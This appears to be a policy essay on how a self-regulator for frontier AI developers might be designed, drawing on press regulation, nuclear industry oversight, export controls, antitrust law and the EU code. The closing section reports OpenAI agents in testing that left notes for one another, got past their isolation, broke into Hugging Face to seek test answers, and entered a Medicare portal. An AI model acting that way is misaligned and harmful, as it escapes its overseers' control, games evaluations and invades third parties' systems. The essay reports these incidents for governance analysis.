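Ministers could refuse the Panel all but the minimum of extra money, or ask Parliament to abolish it. Instead, they delayed section 40 and then persuaded Parliament to repeal it, as the large publishers wanted. There is no public evidence that any minister has tried to influence a decision on recognition. On the British record so far, ministers seem more likely to abandon a recognition system to please a powerful industry than to use the system to control that industry. But Impress has never regulated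 a newspaper that a prime minister fears, so ministers have had little reason to interfere. They would have much more reason to interfere with an AI body that regulated the largest developers.

### The export order against Fable 5

American officials gave in to that temptation in June 2026, when no self-regulator existed. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

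The order followed a report of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, as the source of the report. The head of the export-control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, would not confirm to Congress that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. S&P Global quotes him as saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

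Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Lawfare explains that they take effect immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation normally requires.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

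It is also doubtful whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code.

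The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a large number of a chatbot's answers, a technique known as distillation that Anthropic has often warned about. But the export rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States do not cover compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. If that risk does not make sharing compiled software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

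Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. It had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. No developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so in Anthropic's view the same standard would stop almost every new release. The company still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by law.

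Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. The government therefore kept power over Anthropic's future models even after it lifted the controls.

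### The request to delay GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, in late June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said that at the government's request it would begin with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It cited no legal duty to do so and objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default".

*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company proposed customers, and officials gave feedback on the names. It quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School, who calls the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who proposed licensed private verifiers, similarly complained about a system without consistent rules.

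About 20 partners had access while CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer its questions. The administration then approved a general release, which began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. Quartz (2026) reports that the commerce and treasury secretaries and the national cyber director took part. Altman confirmed that he was still discussing whether the government might take a stake in OpenAI. If it did, the officials who decide when OpenAI can release a model would work for one of its shareholders.

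Eastland and Cook report that both companies thought the government's demands were excessive for the risks it had identified. The request to OpenAI was arguably more worrying for anyone designing a self-regulator. Anthropic received a letter with legal citations that a court could examine, but a rival or customer of OpenAI that lost business because of the delay would have struggled to find a decision to challenge.

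### When the government is the customer

The Pentagon used its contracts against Anthropic earlier in the year. Anthropic had a $200 million contract but would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk. The department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

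Two courts reached different results on designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under two statutes. In August a federal judge in California ruled one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That statute required an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, and a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith was not one. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The judges told Anthropic that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating"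 the product, even without a bad motive.

This ruling matters for any developer code that limits what customers may do with a model, because the Pentagon could use the same reasoning to exclude a company that built such a limit into its model to comply with the code. The ruling covers only defence work, and Anthropic may appeal. For now, a joint code would give its members a political advantage more than a legal one, because the Pentagon could not switch to a rival that had accepted the same limit. The Pentagon might well respond by pressing the self-regulator to delete the rule, or by asking antitrust officials to examine why competitors had agreed to refuse a customer.

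### Would a recognised body have protected the companies?

A recognised body might have helped Anthropic establish the facts. The company and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak gave users anything they could not get from other models, and a trusted team with access to the models could probably have tested that within days. A body with published procedures would also help small start-ups, which could hardly expect to negotiate directly with the commerce secretary, as one of Anthropic's founders did.

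But a favourable report from outside testers does not bind the government. American and British officials had helped to test Fable 5 for weeks before its release, and Commerce stopped it anyway. OpenAI had found that Sol did not reach the highest cyber-risk level in its own safety framework, but Sol was still delayed. Officials could have overruled a self-regulator's certificate in the same way.

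Congress could give the certificate some force by letting Commerce restrict a certified model only if the department published its reasons within a few days and a court could quickly review them, with secret evidence where necessary. Officials could still act in an emergency, but they would have to defend their decision soon enough for a court ruling to make a difference. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in July on benchmarks, timelines and rules for who gets access. Such voluntary standards would make the process more predictable, but they would not limit what Commerce could order.

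Without such a law, the body might make matters worse, because an official could ask it to withhold a certificate and the developer would see only what looked like a technical judgement. Anthropic, by contrast, knew who had stopped Fable 5. The added risk is modest where officials already call companies directly, but it grows if the certificate becomes a condition of sale, because one successful call could then keep a product off the whole American market.

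### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Congress used to protect some regulators from the president by allowing him to dismiss their leaders only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), but overruled that case by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarises the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove officials who exercise it. Under this reasoning, executive power includes making binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing in the government's name.

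The Court ruled only on the trade commission, but the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar bodies at will. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. A new AI agency would have no such history, so any supervisor above an AI self-regulator would answer to the White House, whichever department housed that supervisor.

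Gadinis concludes that AI needs private standards and auditors instead of a federal regulator. Thomas would keep the federal supervisor but argues that independence must now come from the self-regulator's own board, whose members the president cannot dismiss.

His answer protects the directors' jobs better than it protects their decisions. A president who cannot remove a director can still dismiss the head of the supervising agency and appoint someone who will reject the body's budget or rewrite its rules. Directors who know this may do what the president wants before anyone asks them to.

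The courts might also strike down rules that protect the directors from removal. Auditors of public companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up as a private corporation. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court nevertheless treated the board as part of the government for constitutional purposes and struck down rules that made its members hard to remove. The Court distinguished it from the securities industry's own self-regulators because the government had created the board and appointed its members. Thomas's proposed body would be safer if the industry founded it and an independent panel chose its directors. But one of his options would have Congress name the first independent directors in the law, which would make the body more like the accounting board and weaken the protection he is counting on.

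Congress can still control how an agency acts, even if it cannot protect its leaders from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring quorums and supermajority votes. Suppose a five-member supervisor needed four members present to act and four votes to overturn a decision by the self-regulator. A president who dismissed two opponents would leave the supervisor unable to act until the Senate confirmed replacements. The president could therefore stop it from overruling the self-regulator, but could not quickly force it to do so. However, the supervisor would also be slow to correct a self-regulator that had become too lenient with its members.

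### Review by the courts

Judges can protect a self-regulator from ministers, and its members from the self-regulator, only if they have power to hear the case. The leading English case is *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987). Datafin and Norton Opax were competing to buy a printing business. Datafin complained that Norton Opax had broken the City of London's takeover code, and the Takeover Panel rejected the complaint. The Panel was then a private body with no statutory powers and no contract with the bidders, so its lawyers argued that the courts could not review its decisions.

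The Court of Appeal disagreed. The Panel was performing a public function, the government had chosen to rely on it instead of passing a law, and public authorities helped to enforce its decisions. The judges therefore looked at the nature of the Panel's power as well as its source. They still ruled against Datafin, because the Panel had done nothing unlawful.

A British self-regulator for AI could well fall under the same principle, especially if Parliament gave legal advantages to its members. Anyone with a sufficient interest could then ask a judge to quash a decision the body made on a minister's instructions, because English law requires public decision-makers to use their own judgement. The claimant would need evidence of the instructions, which is another reason to record every contact with officials.

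Later judges have applied *Datafin* cautiously. In 1992 the Court of Appeal refused to review the Jockey Club's disqualification of a racehorse belonging to the Aga Khan, because he had agreed to the club's rules by contract. A developer that voluntarily joined a self-regulator might likewise have to sue for breach of contract. *Datafin* matters most to people outside the scheme, such as someone harmed by a model the body wrongly approved, because they have no contract to rely on.

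In the United States, courts have generally treated FINRA as a private body that the Constitution does not bind. A broker appealing a FINRA decision must go to the SEC before any federal court, and after *Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss the SEC's members at will. An AI developer under a similar scheme would have to take a complaint about political pressure to the president's appointees first.

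Court review may also come too late. In *Datafin* the judges expected to let most of the Takeover Panel's decisions stand and to clarify the law for future cases, because bidders and shareholders needed certainty. A developer that lost two months of sales to an improper refusal might win its case but gain only a better rule for its next model.

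## Does the model fit a handful of frontier developers?

Most self-regulators have hundreds or thousands of members, but one for frontier AI might have ten. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that international oversight could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies, because training a frontier model takes scarce and expensive chips. Many steps in making those chips depend on one to three firms.

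A code should be easier to enforce when it covers only a few developers. A regulator with ten members could keep staff at each one, and rivals would soon notice if a member released a model without the usual tests. Members also have reason to worry about each other, since one company's accident can bring trouble for all of them. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into a series of incidents with AI agents covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to the newsletter AI Central.

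### The nuclear industry's self-regulator

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They had seen that an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked when the report was written. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

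INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and a week or two on the report. INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and nearly all the rest got a 2 or a 3. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

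Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer also charged less for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, which none ever tried to do.

Federal law gave utilities another reason to watch each other, because it made a careless competitor a direct financial risk. If a major accident costs more than private insurance covers, every licensed operator must pay an extra premium towards the damage, wherever it happened, as Reddy explains in an essay on AI insurance.

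INPO needed years to gain authority. Slides published by the think tank CSIS record that some members challenged it in its first five years. Its most famous case was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where from December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive problems, including staff asleep on duty. INPO scheduled more inspections, met the owner's managers and wrote increasingly blunt letters. The plant kept running for more than two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to close on 31 March 1987, according to the campaign group TMIA. A panel convened by INPO later condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

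The government regulator closed Peach Bottom after more than two years of peer pressure had failed to fix the plant. INPO did help to remove the managers, but the case is incomplete when told, as it usually is, as the story of INPO's power.

The NRC's role is important even though INPO's inspections are more thorough. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, noted that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. It found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In 1982, however, the NRC had cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. It had also decided about 12 times in two years not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings, unlike the NRC's notices,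 were not public, so people living near the plants might not have learned of the problems.

INPO told the auditors that publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid. That is plausible, but without publicity, outsiders have to take much of INPO's success on trust. The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that some inspections lacked rigour and that INPO depends on the industry's money.

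American nuclear plants have become safer and more reliable since 1979, and INPO probably deserves some of the credit. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 research linking INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and insurers were monitoring the plants, so nobody can say how much INPO would have achieved alone.

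Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO. New reactor companies are less keen. Camacho found that only one of the nine in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's scheme for suppliers, though some of the others said they might join later. The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and its chairman has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

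### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly and state regulators set their prices, so one utility gained almost nothing when another closed a reactor for repairs. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, who can often switch within days.

Competition also makes peer inspection harder. Nuclear companies that compete still help each other. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an Exelon engineer who spent a week advising a plant owned by its competitor Entergy. He helped Entergy run a reactor well without giving away a secret that Exelon's profits depended on. But an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic might learn how it trains its next model. The head of the American offshore drilling regulator raised the same problem when the oil industry considered copying INPO. An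 AI body would need its own examiners, or people on loan from universities and security firms, and would lose some of the expertise that makes INPO's teams good.

Nuclear operators also profit from safety sooner than AI developers do. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a plant that avoids shutdowns is both safer and more profitable. Some AI safety work, such as protecting model weights from theft, also benefits the developer financially. But a month of testing for biological risk delays sales, and if the tests prevent a disaster, most of the people they protect are not the developer's customers.

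AI developers also have less reason than nuclear operators to fear that one company's accident would ruin them all. A meltdown anywhere could stop new reactors everywhere. After an AI accident, governments might restrict every developer, or customers might move to a competitor that looked safer. Developers can't know which would happen, and an optimistic one may expect to gain from a rival's accident.

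Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. Drawing on lessons from nuclear power and aviation, they conclude that voluntary initiatives can use developers' expertise to deal with new risks. They also make recommendations to national regulators. The nuclear record supports including these, because INPO had a licensing authority behind it from the start, and the United States has no equivalent authority for AI.

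### When breaking the code pays

A simple model from game theory shows how competition can undo a code. Suppose developers compete in rounds, each lasting from one major model release to the next. A developer earns C in a round when everyone follows the code, N when nobody does, and D when it alone breaks the code. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one.

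If the developer always complies, its earnings are worth C + wC + w²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − w). If it breaks the code now, it gets D once. The others then abandon the code, so it gets N in every later round, worth wN/(1 − w) today. Complying is at least as good when

w ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

With C = 6, N = 2 and D = 10, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.50. If being first to release becomes more valuable and D rises to 18, the threshold is 12/16, or 0.75. A developer with a w of 0.6 would follow the code in the first case and break it in the second.

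The formula assumes that:

- D is greater than C, and C is greater than N;
- the developers are alike, and their payoffs stay the same from round to round;
- everyone discovers a breach before the next round starts;
- the others respond by dropping the code permanently, and nobody then gains by returning to it alone;
- no one knows of a final round.

Economists generally expect small groups to cooperate more easily, and the same formula shows why. If a firm that cheats on a price-fixing cartel of n equal firms takes the whole market for one round, and competition then reduces everyone's profit to zero, the threshold is 1 − 1/n. That is 0.80 for five firms and 0.98 for fifty. Frontier AI has few developers, but D may be unusually large. The first developer to reach a capability might win customers, investors and staff and keep them for years.

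The last assumption is also doubtful for AI, because some people in the industry think one company may soon gain a lead nobody can close. The value of w includes the chance that there will be a next round worth competing in. If a developer believes there is a 30 per cent chance that this round settles the race, its w cannot be above 0.7, however patient it is.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If a breach stays hidden for two rounds, the developer collects D twice before the others react, so w² must now reach the old threshold. That requires a w of about 0.71 when D is 10, and about 0.87 when D is 18. Rivals can see that a model is on sale, but not whether its maker skipped a test or is already using a stronger model internally.

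A self-regulator can change these numbers in two ways. Examiners inside the companies would shorten the delay before anyone discovers a breach. Fines would reduce the gain from a breach, and an expected penalty of 8 would bring D back from 18 to 10 and the threshold back to 0.50. If the regulator catches only half of all breaches, the fine has to be 16, nearly three times what a developer earns in a round of honest compliance. Penalties as light or as rarely used as those of the press regulators would be too weak to have this effect.

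Fines have another advantage over the punishment in the model, because if the other developers responded to a breach by dropping their own safeguards, the public would suffer far more than the company that cheated.

### When one member leaves

Suppose five developers split a $200 million budget equally, paying $40 million each. If one leaves, the body can cut its budget to $160 million or charge the other four $50 million each. If it raises the fee, a developer that thinks membership is worth no more than $45 million a year will leave too, and the remaining three will owe about $67 million each. Unless the body cuts its budget, each departure raises F, the fee in the joining condition, for those who stay. By contrast, if FINRA's 3,000 or so members all paid the same, losing one would raise the others' fees by about 0.03 per cent.

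A departure could raise the remaining members' fees by more if fees depended on size instead of being split equally. If the largest of the five paid 40 per cent, its departure would leave the other four to find another $80 million between them, raising their fees by two-thirds.

A member's departure might matter more than the loss of its fees. The regulator could no longer examine a fifth of the frontier developers, and the remaining four would be following rules that a direct competitor could ignore. A large member can therefore get concessions just by suggesting it might leave. A contract could require two years' notice, with full fees during that period, and could keep the departing company bound by the code for any model it had begun to train. These terms would slow a collapse, but to prevent one, a company must be worse off outside, as a nuclear operator would be because of its insurer.

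### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's code for general-purpose AI is the best available test of whether competing developers will accept common rules. Thirteen independent experts drafted it and the European Commission's AI Office enforces the law behind it, so it is not self-regulation, but companies choose whether to sign.

The code, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories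 could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show this in some other way.

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. None of the large Chinese developers had done so.

Meta refused to sign the code, which its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta did join another European code, on labelling AI-generated content, in July 2026, as Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports. xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it called the copyright rules "clearly over-reach" and said other parts of the Act and the code would badly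 harm innovation.

xAI's choice suggests that a code covering only catastrophic risks could attract more developers than a broader one. The EU could let xAI choose one chapter because the Act still applied to everything in the other two. A body with no law behind it would have to accept that a member who signed part of its code had no duties under the rest.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's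 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

One set of requests went to some of the most advanced developers and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. The news site Arab48 reported in October that Chinese companies were among those contacted. Firms that had already been cooperating therefore avoided the second request, which is a small sign that cooperation brings lighter treatment. The Commission has not named the recipients, so this doesn't show whether signing has the same effect.

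In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. Both companies had signed the code, but they still had incidents and still faced questions about them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter in which three research and campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself, and to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where answers are inadequate. There are no public reports so far that the EU has used any of those stronger powers.

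### Antitrust

Competition law is a greater problem for a small industry than for a large one. If the five leading AI developers agreed to delay a product, most customers would have to wait, whereas customers could go elsewhere if 5 of 3,000 brokers did the same.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from competing on price because it thought cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to pause development because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

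Officials also have reason to be suspicious of technical cooperation, because companies have used it to avoid improving their products. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Members of an AI safety body could do something similar by agreeing not to exceed its code.

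The legal risk depends on what the members agree to do. Agreeing on a test for biological risk is fairly safe. So is a rule that a developer must fix a model that fails the test before releasing it, especially if independent directors apply the rule. An agreement that every member will hold back its next model for six months, whatever its test results, is much riskier. But a collective pause is what developers would most want to coordinate if the danger came from the speed of the race rather than from any one model.

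Several partial protections from competition law already exist. The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers and rivals can still sue and, if they win, collect three times their losses. A 2004 US law limits what a standards body must pay to the actual loss if the body has notified the government of its work, but the law does not cover the companies taking part. European law can exempt an agreement that benefits consumers, provided it does not eliminate competition in much of the market. That condition would be hard to meet if nearly every frontier developer had signed the agreement.

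Thomas prefers an act of Congress because FINRA's statutory role lets it coordinate rival brokers without antitrust liability. A sensible exemption for AI would cover shared tests, incident reports, and delays that an independent board orders for a fixed period. It would exclude prices, customers and wages, and let an outsider challenge a delay that had no safety reason. British-style recognition would provide none of this, because certifying that a regulator is independent does not change competition law.

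### Do codes protect the companies that write them?

AI Central accuses the leading developers of using safety rules to lock out competitors. Its evidence is that the White House accord calls only for controls that the signatories already have. The accord also states that it may make sense to write such measures into law. If Congress did so, the six signatories would comply on the first day, while smaller developers and makers of open models would have to build the controls from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the laboratories' safety campaign as an attempt to build a moat.

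Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance adds little to the barrier to entry. He is right about the largest developers. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take up 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion budget but 10 per cent of a $200 million one. A threshold like the one Thomas proposes would exempt a company with the smaller budget until it trained a much larger model, by which time it would presumably have more money.

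Cost aside, the founders could exclude a competitor by writing tests that suit their own way of building models, or by taking longer to approve a newcomer's models. They could also learn about its plans from the information it had to submit. Publishing the tests and setting the same deadlines for everyone would help prevent biased tests and slower approvals. To protect a newcomer's plans, the body would have to keep commercial information away from directors who work for developers.

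The charge of entrenchment is hard to reconcile with the charge that the accord is an empty promise, since an empty promise would not seriously burden competitors. AI Central argues that the accord is empty now but would become a burden once it was law. That is possible, but it depends on a statute nobody has written, and a legislature could apply the same rules only to the largest companies, as SB 53 partly does.

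### Open and foreign models

A developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw the model after release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, so a regulator's order to withdraw the model achieves very little. Developers therefore have to test an open model before release. Because some users will deliberately remove the safeguards, the tests also need to cover what happens when they do.

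This treatment is stricter because of the difference in what can be undone afterwards. The EU takes a related approach. Its AI Act excuses some open models from certain paperwork, but Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption ends where frontier models begin. Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of its latest model, Muse Spark 1.3.

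Foreign developers are harder to reach. The EU can apply its law to any company that offers a model in Europe, but a private American body has no such power. Strong models from outside the scheme would also make members less willing to comply, because customers who want fewer restrictions can switch to those models. In the model above, with D at 10 and N at 2, if this competition cut the payoff from shared compliance from 6 to 4, the threshold would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. The threshold would rise by the same amount if the payoff from shared compliance stayed at 6 and the payoff from cheating, D, grew from 10 to 18.

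Other countries might not accept the American body's judgement either. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to treat an industry-funded American organisation as the authority on international standards. Separate recognition bodies could partly solve this. If Britain and the EU each certified that the American regulator's tests met their own criteria, a developer could use one set of results in all three places. But Britain and the EU would probably insist on seeing the evidence, and the American government might not allow that.

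### Recognition criteria for AI

The press charter has strict rules on independence and publicity, but the regulator recognised under it has never issued a fine. INPO would fail the charter's criteria because its board is made up of industry executives and its grades are secret, yet it can help end a chief executive's career. Criteria for AI would need elements of both.

| Matter | Press charter | INPO | Possible AI criterion |
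|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Most members independent of the press; no serving editors | Senior industry executives | An independent majority; developers' staff may advise but not decide cases |
| When it acts | Mostly after a complaint about something already published | Regular inspections of every site | Access to every covered model before release, including models for internal use |
| Power to stop | Cannot prevent publication | None in law; the NRC can close a plant | Can withhold approval of a release, with a fast appeal |
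| Publicity | Publishes members' compliance records | Grades go to chief executives; the insurer may see them | Publishes results and reasons; keeps dangerous details secret |
| Method | Judges conduct against a written code | Grades performance against broad objectives | States the error in each test and repeats it after major changes |
| Membership | Open to any publisher on fair terms | Every utility with a nuclear plant | Open on fair terms; publishes which frontier developers are missing |

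The press regulator exists largely to provide redress to people whom newspapers have wronged, and an apology or correction can do that at least partly. Nobody can undo the release of a model that has helped someone make a biological weapon, so the scheme would have to centre on access before release instead of complaints. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies currently let outside testers in at their own discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. A recognition body should refuse a certificate to any regulator whose members can grant access on those terms. It would also need to check that examiners get both the version the public will use and the model without its safeguards.

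INPO's rule of working only on safety is worth copying exactly. Ellis, its former head, lists this among five reasons for its success. The oil spill commission wanted any similar body for drilling to stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because the institute lobbied against safety regulation. The industry put its new Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute anyway. An AI criterion could forbid the self-regulator to lobby for its members.

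Security clearance would create a conflict that the press charter did not face. Examiners who handle details of cyberattacks or biological weapons may need clearance, and in most countries only the government can grant it. Officials could keep a critical examiner out by delaying the paperwork, without giving a public reason. The regulator could limit the damage by requiring clearance only for the few posts that need it and publishing how many applications officials had refused or left pending. The recognition body would need some cleared staff of its own to check the most important decisions.

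Writing today's tests into the criteria would be a mistake while the methods are still so unsettled. A recognition body could instead ask how the regulator chooses its tests, whether a second team gets the same result, and when the regulator retires a test that is no longer informative. It could also plant a flaw in a practice model and see whether the regulator's examiners find it. A regulator could pass these checks and still miss a danger nobody had thought to test for, so its certificates should list what the examiners did not test.

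## How would each design have handled the incidents of 2026?

Twice in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The company was training or testing the agents at the time, so a regulator that only examines models before release would probably not have been watching.

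### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products, and it relied on isolation from the internet to contain the agents.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service. Late that month a team noticed this and saw that some agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged a test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of the internal service. The responders shut it down and fixed the flaws they knew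 about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, connected it with the breach the next day, and told Hugging Face. It disclosed its role publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

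OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know how the agents had been communicating, although some colleagues had seen the agents do this in May. The company later quarantined the model mainly responsible, which it had never intended to release, and delayed some training runs.

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May sightings, the alarm of 27 June and the discovery of 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) relies on OpenAI's own report for its account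 of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but outsiders still depend largely on its account of its own mistakes.

### The Medicare files

The other break-in happened earlier but took longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government gave to parliament in November. On 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

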